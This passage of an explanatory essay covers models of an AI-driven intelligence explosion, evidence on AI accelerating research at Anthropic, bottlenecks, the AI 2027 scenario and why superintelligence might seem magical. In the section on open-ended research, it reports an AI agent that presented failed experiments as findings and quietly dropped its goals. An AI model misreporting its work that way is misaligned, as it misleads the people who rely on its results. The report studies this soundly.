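With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β. Jones's model has β above zero, so p is below 1 and progress fizzles out. Industries have avoided this by employing more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, documents this increase and is the source of the eighteen-fold rise in chip research that Thorstad uses against Bostrom.

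AI changes the result because it can add to L. Suppose AI systems do all the research. If they become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so the research labour is L = C × A, where C is compute. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

In a software-driven intelligence explosion, compute stays fixed, so everything except A is constant. The equation then has the form k × A^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. Automation adds λ to the exponent because every gain in efficiency enlarges the research staff, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas subtracts β.

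Many papers instead report r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It equals λ/β. This follows from steady growth, in which research effort L rises by a small percentage g each year and the percentage growth of efficiency A stays constant. L^λ then rises by λ × g each year, so A^(−β) must fall by the same amount, which means A must rise by (λ/β) × g. Cumulative effort also rises by g each year in steady growth, so efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of cumulative effort.

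Both p and r exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but they are different quantities. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, then p is 1.3 and r is 2. Some papers, including Ord's, use the letter r for the growth exponent p, so "r = 1.3" in one paper can describe the same process as "r = 2" in another.

Bloom's evidence that ideas are getting harder to find shows that β is above zero, but a loop fizzles out only if β is also above λ. Chip research rose eighteen-fold over 43 years, which is a little over four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period. That puts r at about 5, meaning that each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of the transistor count, even though ideas for better chips became much harder to find. If chips had done all that research themselves, and nobody had needed to build factories,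 the process would have been far above the threshold. Researchers have to estimate r for AI software separately, from the history of AI software.

### Six months to the first doubling

A small difference in r has large effects over time. Suppose that β is 1, so that p and r are equal, compute is fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last: 6 months, then 5.2, then 4.5. The infinite series adds up to about 46 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last (6 months, then 6.9, then 7.9), and the series has no finite total.

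| Gain in efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 40 months | 30 months | 23 months |
| 1,024-fold (10 doublings) | 10 years | 5 years | 35 months |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 50 years | 10 years | 43 months |
| About a trillion-fold (40 doublings) | 857 years | 20 years | 46 months |

The three cases look similar at first. Two doublings take about 13 months if r is 0.8 and about 11 months if r is 1.2, so only very precise data could distinguish them early on. Ord warns that loops near the boundary are extremely sensitive to small differences, and the available measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy.

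The example also requires an unusual assumption. If β is 1 and r is 1.2, λ must be 1.2, so researchers become more productive as their number grows. Ord caps λ at 1, as is usual. With λ at 1, an r of 1.2 needs a β of about 0.83, and the doublings then add up to about 55 months. But the cap comes from experience with people. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, argued that multiplying a machine's capacity by some number would multiply its scientific output by much more. He reasoned that human scientists share ideas slowly through speech, while the parts of a large machine could quickly access everything in one another.

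### Infinity as a warning

In the same paper, Solomonoff modelled a feedback loop in hardware. The computing power that a dollar bought was doubling about every four years, and he assumed that this pace depended on the size of the computer-science community. Adding an artificial community as large as the human one would therefore cut the doubling time to two years. As computing got cheaper, the same money would buy more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

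How soon the model reached infinity depended on spending. If a year's budget could buy machines equal to a tenth of the human community at the starting price, it took about 11 years. With ten times that budget it took less than five years, and with a tenth of it, more than 21. The model reached infinity with any budget above zero.

Solomonoff did not believe his own prediction of infinite growth. In science, he wrote, such a result usually means that the equations stop being valid near the infinite point. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, because this had always required radically new technologies, and nobody had yet discovered the ones that would be needed later. He considered infinity "a bit high" and instead estimated growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

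Economists have often chosen equations that rule out infinite growth. Sandberg thinks this is a mistake, because a model can describe the present and near future accurately even if it fails later. Physicists still use theories of gravity that contain infinities, though they recognise that the theories break down at those points.

Researchers have also looked for the exact boundary between exponential growth and a singularity. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modelled a world in which computers produce knowledge and knowledge produces faster computers. Growth was exponential if computing power rose in proportion to knowledge, but reached a singularity if computing power rose with the square of knowledge. The singularity first appeared somewhere between these two cases, where he had expected none, but he could not solve the equations in that range.

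Ord finds the boundary by adding up the time needed for every small step of improvement. If the total is finite, there is a singularity. A rate of improvement equal to A × log A gives faster than exponential growth but no singularity. The second doubling takes roughly half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and the tenth a tenth as long. These times shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite.

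Such growth can still be extremely fast. If the first doubling took six months and the rest followed this pattern, ten doublings would take under 18 months, half the time they take when r is 1.2 in the table. A thousand doublings would take about 45 months and a million about seven years, but a singularity would never occur. Ord finds the A × log A form plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil also preferred this form, because he could not see how a finite world could hold infinite knowledge.

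### Every loop takes time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous. If r is 1.2, the fortieth doubling in the table would take about 20 hours, and the sixtieth a little over one hour. But developers, human or machine, have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one.

In August 2026, Ord corrected the standard models by including the generation time, which is how long one cycle of self-improvement takes. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but a step in AI development can last months or years.

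If the generation time stays fixed, there can be no singularity, however large the gains. By any given date, the system has completed only a finite number of loops, and each loop has added a finite amount. Ord proves that a singularity requires two conditions, neither of which can make up for a failure of the other:

- Generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps.
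- The gains, added together, must carry capability past every finite level.

Suppose the second loop takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, while each loop multiplies capability by 2^A, an astronomically large factor. There is no singularity, because the total time is infinite. Now suppose the times shrink slightly faster, so that infinitely many loops fit into a finite time, while the gains shrink from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on. This does produce a singularity, because the sum of the gains has no limit. A curve becomes vertical when its rise is infinitely large compared with the time it takes, and in a process made of steps, this can happen only if the time per step shrinks towards zero.

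In the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and so on. This model meets both conditions, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no loop can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. After four years, speed has risen 64-fold.

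This minimum, or floor, removes the singularity, but the process is still fast. Once the floor is reached, speed doubles every month, a 4,096-fold rise each year. With a floor of six months, speed would be 16 times its starting level after four years and would then rise only fourfold a year. So in practice, the length of this minimum matters far more than whether the idealised equation reaches infinity.

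Doubling times cannot replace generation times in this test. If every loop takes a month but multiplies capability by ever larger factors, the doubling time shrinks towards zero and growth is faster than exponential, yet capability is finite at every date. Ord therefore sees such growth as the normal result of a very strong feedback loop, whereas it was a rare exception in the older equations.

### The phases of an explosion

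Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops are already short, since an AI can rewrite its scaffold (the software that connects it to tools and manages its work) in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so repeated rewrites would soon stop helping. Training a better underlying model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. Automation could shorten each of these loops, but each probably has a minimum length.

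If each loop also improved capability by a constant percentage, an explosion would go through four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at roughly today's pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
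4. Capability nears a ceiling, which might come from physics, hardware, algorithms or data, and the curve levels off.

Equations with p above 1 could describe the second phase well and still be wrong about everything after it. Moving from one exponential to a faster one may also have a precedent. Sandberg describes how Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world economic output over two million years. Three exponential periods, corresponding to hunting, farming and industry, fitted the data better than a single curve heading for infinity. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting period, every 909 years in the farming period and every 6.3 years in the industrial one. But estimates for the distant past are rough, and three periods are not much evidence for predicting a fourth.

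An acceleration might also end before AI takes over all the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI speeds up only some parts of its own development. If AI can improve only one of two training processes that each use half the compute, for example, overall efficiency can at most double. Progress might accelerate strongly for a while and then stall because of the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. So a p above 1 today doesn't show that p will stay there. Ord adds that a p below 1 today doesn't rule out a later explosion, because whether there is a singularity depends on the whole future curve.

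### What is growing?

The choice of scale changes the growth exponent p, just as it changes how progress in chess looks. Suppose a measure of AI capability was 10, 100, 10,000 and 100,000,000 in four successive years. A researcher using these scores would conclude that p was above 1, while another using their base-10 logarithms (1, 2, 4 and 8) would conclude that p was exactly 1.

A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale. If a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that if two measures can grow without limit only together, then either both have a singularity or neither does.

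Some common measures do not meet this requirement. Suppose an AI goes from getting 90% of its tasks right to 99% and then 99.9%, so that it averages one mistake per 10 tasks, then per 100, then per 1,000. If it reaches 100%, the number of tasks per mistake becomes infinite, but the AI has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes only from the choice of measurement. He thinks the time horizon has the same weakness, because a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

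In the version of Jones's model with AI labour, A stands for efficiency. This avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, but it limits the result to growth in the number of AI researchers, not their ability. If A rises a thousandfold, the same chips can run a thousand times as many researchers, each as capable as before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". He regards it as something like a minimum estimate, because the researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would when that brought greater gains.

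### Fast progress below the threshold

Progress can also be very fast when r is below 1. The calculation in the table keeps compute fixed, but developers keep buying chips. If compute grows at a steady rate, software efficiency in Jones's equation eventually grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as compute. When r is 0.8, that factor is 4, so if compute doubled once a year, efficiency would eventually double four times a year. Cunningham and colleagues add an economic loop, in which better AI earns more money to buy more chips. With that loop included, progress could accelerate by itself even when software alone would fizzle out, although they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

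Automation could also make progress much faster at the start, which can matter even if progress then slows. Suppose human researchers have been doubling software efficiency every six months, and automation suddenly provides a hundred times as much research labour. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, progress becomes about 40 times faster, so the next doubling takes less than five days.

Since r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. But the first ten doublings still take only about three months, compared with five years at the old pace, and the first twenty take about 15 months, compared with ten years. This would be an intelligence explosion in the compressed-years sense, even though the loop was fizzling out from the start. Steady progress at the old pace would have caught up by the fortieth doubling, after about 21 years.

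## Is AI research already speeding itself up enough?

Anthropic estimates that its AI model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Chan and colleagues report that this share was 1% in March and that it covers work AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic sorted its model-development work into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. Outsiders cannot check the ratings because the company published only the totals, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

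How much AI speeds up research depends on more than its share of the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74% and can run experiments that nobody would have had time for. It could also be smaller, if staff spend much of the time they save checking what the AI did.

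Other figures measure activity. Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day, and a hundredfold rise over six months in the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models. But more code doesn't necessarily mean better AI. They also cite a comparison that comes closer to measuring research skill. Anthropic compared the decisions of its models and its researchers during AI research, and Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

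People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are also unreliable. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the typical respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and its speed by three. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier research in which people overestimated their gains. A 2025 METR trial, for example, found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

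A new trial could settle the matter, but METR (2026) reported in February that a growing number of developers had declined to take part in its attempt because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones who gained least from AI, so the trial would have underestimated how much it helps.

### What the capability tests measure

METR's time horizons measure what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for research. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time people took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR could therefore fit a curve for each model and estimate its time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

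In March 2025, the best model could complete about half of the tasks that take a person about an hour. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR had measured this task length at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, near the upper limit of what its tasks could measure. Chan and colleagues estimate that the length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer and found that the models were still improving fast. A model may need far less time than a person to do these tasks, and a model that reaches 16 hours on this measure still fails half of the tasks of that length.

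Time horizons also come mainly from tasks whose success is easy to check, while success in much of research is harder to check. METR also tried some tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

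The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many different tests into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after about April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began too early for AI to have been doing much AI research. It coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the successful ones. In another analysis, Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where it is easy to check whether an attempt succeeded.

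The index has the same problem of scale as Chalmers's measure of intelligence. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. A rise from 150 to 155 may be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 155 to 160, so gaining twice as many points per year does not necessarily mean making twice as much progress.

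### Two and a half people inside Anthropic

Anthropic concedes that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. METR got access to some of this evidence when its staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use.

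Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

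Such estimates depend heavily on when the analyst starts the faster period. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on an earlier version of the same data, Anthropic's progress went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast, if the faster period started with Claude Opus 4.5. If it started one model later, with Opus 4.6, progress went from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. The second increase is larger because the new trend covered only the two months up to an unusually strong model.

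METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Readers cannot judge the 80% for themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

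In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

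She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One doubling of research speed doesn't show whether it will compound. A new supply of AI labour makes research faster even when the returns are too low to keep the acceleration going, so people should expect a doubling at the start of either an intelligence explosion or an acceleration that fades.

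### Research without an answer key

The strongest evidence that AI cannot yet do research on its own comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an AI agent the research question from each. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to run its underlying model (Claude Opus 4.8), additional credit for experiments, and web access. It could not look up the answers because they had not been published. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would any conference submission.

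Both rejected it, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had handled all the engineering without help, and its early ideas resembled the authors' own. But it tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, and when they failed, it presented the failure as a finding. It dropped its most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. The agent also sent its drafts to AI reviewers, who raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and it responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

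Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. However, Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same faults when they repeated the experiment on one of the questions with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its own software tools. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Repeating the test on those, with new unpublished papers, would show whether research judgment is improving as quickly as the time horizons are.

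### What past research implies

Most estimates of the loop's strength concern r, the returns to research effort. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it in 2025 from the history of three fields of AI research. They used the number of people publishing in a field as a measure of research effort, compared its growth with the growth in the efficiency of the field's algorithms, and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Tadepalli compares these figures with two others, by Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess and by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden for computer vision:

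| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, the threshold for acceleration after full automation. That is the most relevant field, but its estimate may be too high. Compute grew rapidly over the same years, and some improvements to algorithms help only on very large computers, so the estimate may include progress that researchers could not have made with a fixed stock of chips. However, most of these estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Counting authors could bias the result either way, depending on where the field's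 boundaries are.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how fast an explosion could be. On average across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly today's pace, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before it. Nine doublings therefore take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

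A λ of 1.40 is above the usual cap of 1, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on this. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the growth rate rises tenfold in about 23 months. The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed from adding millions of automated researchers. The conclusion depends more on the assumptions that AI has already taken over all the research, that r stays well above 1, and that nothing else slows progress.

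### Fifteen percent a point

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while people still do much of the work. They note that both the inputs to AI research and the efficiency of AI algorithms have roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of research effort has produced about one doubling of efficiency. Based on the past relation between compute and test scores, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. For progress to accelerate by itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point.

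To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point over the 16 points. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half, but it needs to double.

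The 9% is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overestimate their gains and labour is only one input to research. But the latest points may add more than the average, as AI moves from suggesting lines of code to running whole projects. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on this model Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its research 15% more productive, which the company could test.

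The shortfall may be much larger, because AI may help researchers less than the 9% figure implies. At 9% per point, doubling the loop's strength would be more than enough. If the gain were only 3% per point, the total gain since February 2025 would be about 1.6 times instead of four, and the loop would have to be about five times as strong.

METR's survey suggests a gain of about that size. Its respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. If the ECI rose by about 15 points in that year, their estimates rose by about 3% per point. But the survey covered technical workers in general, and Anthropic's researchers may gain more.

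It is also unclear how much more productive staff speed up progress. When Anthropic reported the fourfold gain, it added that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much, or about a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that making staff five times faster would be enough. If METR is right that the pace of progress had nearly doubled by October, Redwood's guess looks much closer than Anthropic's.

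### Two conditions at once

Tadepalli (October 2026) doubts that a single number can describe the loop. The standard model assumes that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI gets done per unit of compute on those tasks.

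A software-driven explosion needs AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but the tasks people still do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but a fixed stock of chips supplies no more AI labour to do them. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1.

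For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a given task falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the research workforce grows by a factor of about 2.4. That makes r about 1.07, very close to the boundary. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. From the spread of task lengths in METR's collection, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software, which gives an r of 3.45.

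To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. An explosion followed in 49% of the runs. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. In 7%, efficiency improved fast enough but capability did not, and in the remaining 7% neither did. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose and on data from before AI did much research.

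He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because it had the lower r in 80% of runs. But this depends on time horizons being a fair guide to research as a whole. Time horizons are measured on tasks with clear goals, and if AI is slower to master the kind of judgment that Kirgis and colleagues tested, his capability figure is too high. He also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training.

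Better measurements of how fast efficiency improves would help most in answering this question. When the runs are ranked by that rate, none in the slowest fifth produced an intelligence explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ tenfold.

### Four possible bottlenecks

METR saw no obvious obstacle to Anthropic's research speeding up further over the next year. At least four things could hold back a longer or much larger acceleration.

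**Compute for experiments.** AI developers use most of their research compute for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A million extra researchers with no extra chips would have to wait for compute, unless they could learn more from each experiment by planning it better or making it smaller.

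In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute by looking at how the mix of the two varied with their relative prices. Their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues read the data as showing that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not help in that case, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the final runs by the same factor. If small experiments are a good guide to large models, the obstacle may disappear.

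A company could settle this by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers, more compute or both, and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of extra staff, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress in each case.

Training compute could cause a similar problem. One study found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If the best new ideas work only on ever larger computers, an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips will run short of ideas it can use. Measuring the same improvements at several scales would show how serious the problem is.

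Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In programming and mathematics, developers have partly avoided this limit by having models produce their own attempts and training them on the ones that pass a check. This method suits AI research, where a program can test whether a change makes training faster, but not biology, where the check may be an experiment that takes weeks. It would be useful to measure how much training on checkable problems improves performance on problems without a quick check. Companies could also publish what they spend on data, since outsiders know very little about it.

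**Tasks that resist automation.** Tasks that AI cannot speed up limit the pace of AI research as a whole, which is Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. They need not stop an explosion if their share keeps shrinking. Davidson and colleagues showed in 2026 that automating both software and hardware research can overcome such bottlenecks, provided automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Nobody outside the companies knows which tasks remain or how fast their number is falling. Anthropic's list of 378 categories, with a rating for each and an update every few months, would provide much of this information.

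A large training run can take three months or more. If research went ten times as fast but training did not speed up, the field would make two and a half years' worth of progress at today's rate during a three-month run, and the model would be badly out of date when it was finished. Developers can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly training an existing model further, and more efficient methods shorten the runs. To tell whether that is enough, researchers need to know the time between model generations and the share of each generation's gains that comes from further training of an old model.

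### The AI 2027 scenario so far

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of an intelligence explosion at a fictional American company. By early 2026 in the story, AI assistants have made the company's algorithms improve 50% faster. In 2027, AI takes over the research, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

Many people considered this far too fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey about a different measure, the combined growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency. Experts gave a median 20% chance that this growth would triple in speed by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* attributed the recent pace to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which could probably not continue for much more than another year, after which the doubling time might lengthen back to seven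 months. The growth of time horizons has not slowed so far.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from METR's assessment that reality is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The comparison is rough, because *AI 2027* counts only progress in algorithms, while METR counted all progress, including gains from more compute. If software accounts for 46% of progress, as Tadepalli assumes for time horizons, an overall speed-up of 1.7 times would require algorithms to improve about two and a half times as fast. Under METR's lower estimate, which includes other developers' models, algorithms would need to improve about 1.7 times as fast.

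Either figure is above the story's 50% for early 2026, but matching its early chapters is not strong evidence for the later ones, because progress up to this point would look much the same whether it later exploded or fizzled out. The story's next large step comes in March 2027, when the company has an AI that programs better than any person and runs hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Even then, the company's algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because bottlenecks slow the research.

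## Why do some people expect a superintelligence to seem magical?

The idea that a superintelligence would seem magical owes much to the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark that "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." According to the University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law*, this is the third of his three laws and appears in the 1973 revision of his book *Profiles of the Future*. The friar Roger Bacon had made the same point in the thirteenth century, when he wrote that uneducated people took many secrets of art and nature for magic. So had Mark Twain in his 1889 novel *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court*, in which an engineer stranded in the past passes for a wizard by using nineteenth-century knowledge.

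Clarke's law implies that whether a technology seems magical depends on what the observer already knows. Clarke's favourite example was himself, in a 1999 foreword that Arsov (2025) reproduces in *Quotes*. He wrote that in 1962 he would have believed in a book-sized object that held a whole library, but not that any imaginable technology could instantly find any word in it and display that word in scores of typefaces, because he remembered machines that cast type from molten lead. By 1999, word processors in millions of homes were doing more than that.

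The law doesn't require anyone to believe in magic. According to the University of Warwick page, characters in much science fiction who cannot explain an alien machine still assume that it works by scientific principles. People who have lived through decades of new technology would probably assume the same.

### Four meanings of "magical"

In the essay that contains the law, reprinted in *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke divides modern machines into two classes. Archimedes or Leonardo da Vinci could have understood a diesel engine or a helicopter once they got over their surprise at the workmanship. A television set or a nuclear reactor would have baffled them, because it depends on parts of physics that nobody had discovered. All these machines might have seemed magical to them, but for different reasons. Applied to a superintelligence, the word can mean at least four things:

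- **Extreme skill.** The system does a familiar task far better than people thought anyone could.
- **Unforeseen means.** The system gets a result by a route that observers did not think of, although it uses only natural laws they know.
- **Unknown laws.** The system uses facts about nature that observers have not discovered.
- **Lasting bafflement.** Observers cannot understand the result even after a full and patient explanation.

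A superintelligence might seem magical because it has extreme skill, because it uses unknown laws, or because its methods baffle people at first or are permanently beyond their understanding. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. A chess program can have extreme skill without using any unknown laws. A nuclear reactor would have baffled Archimedes at first, but physics students now learn how one works, so he might have learned too.

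### Predicting the win without the moves

The main argument for expecting a superintelligence to use means that people cannot foresee comes from a chess example in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose that Garry Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G, and a weak player tries to guess their moves. The weak player can only pick whichever move looks best, so the guess would be the same whether Kasparov or Mr. G was about to move. Yet the weak player can still believe that Kasparov is better. This belief implies that Kasparov will probably win, so a string of defeats would show it to be wrong.

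Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but can confidently predict the destination. That prediction requires knowing that the driver wants to reach the airport, plans well enough to get there, and knows the roads.

One reader of the essay thought this was unremarkable. If someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, anyone can predict the temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader added that people know exactly how a thermostat works and almost nothing about how Kasparov chooses his moves, but his track record shows that he can beat ordinary masters.

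The comparison makes the argument more ordinary but also exposes a weakness, since no superintelligence has a track record. Confidence that one would succeed at some enormous task has to be based on something else, such as how weaker systems have done on smaller tasks. The argument also assumes that success is possible. Kasparov's skill is a good reason to expect him to beat Mr. G from the usual starting position, but not if he starts with only a king.

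### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

Yudkowsky later named this kind of unpredictability. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), he calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot predict precisely what it can and can't do. An agent can be uncontainable in one setting but not in another. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

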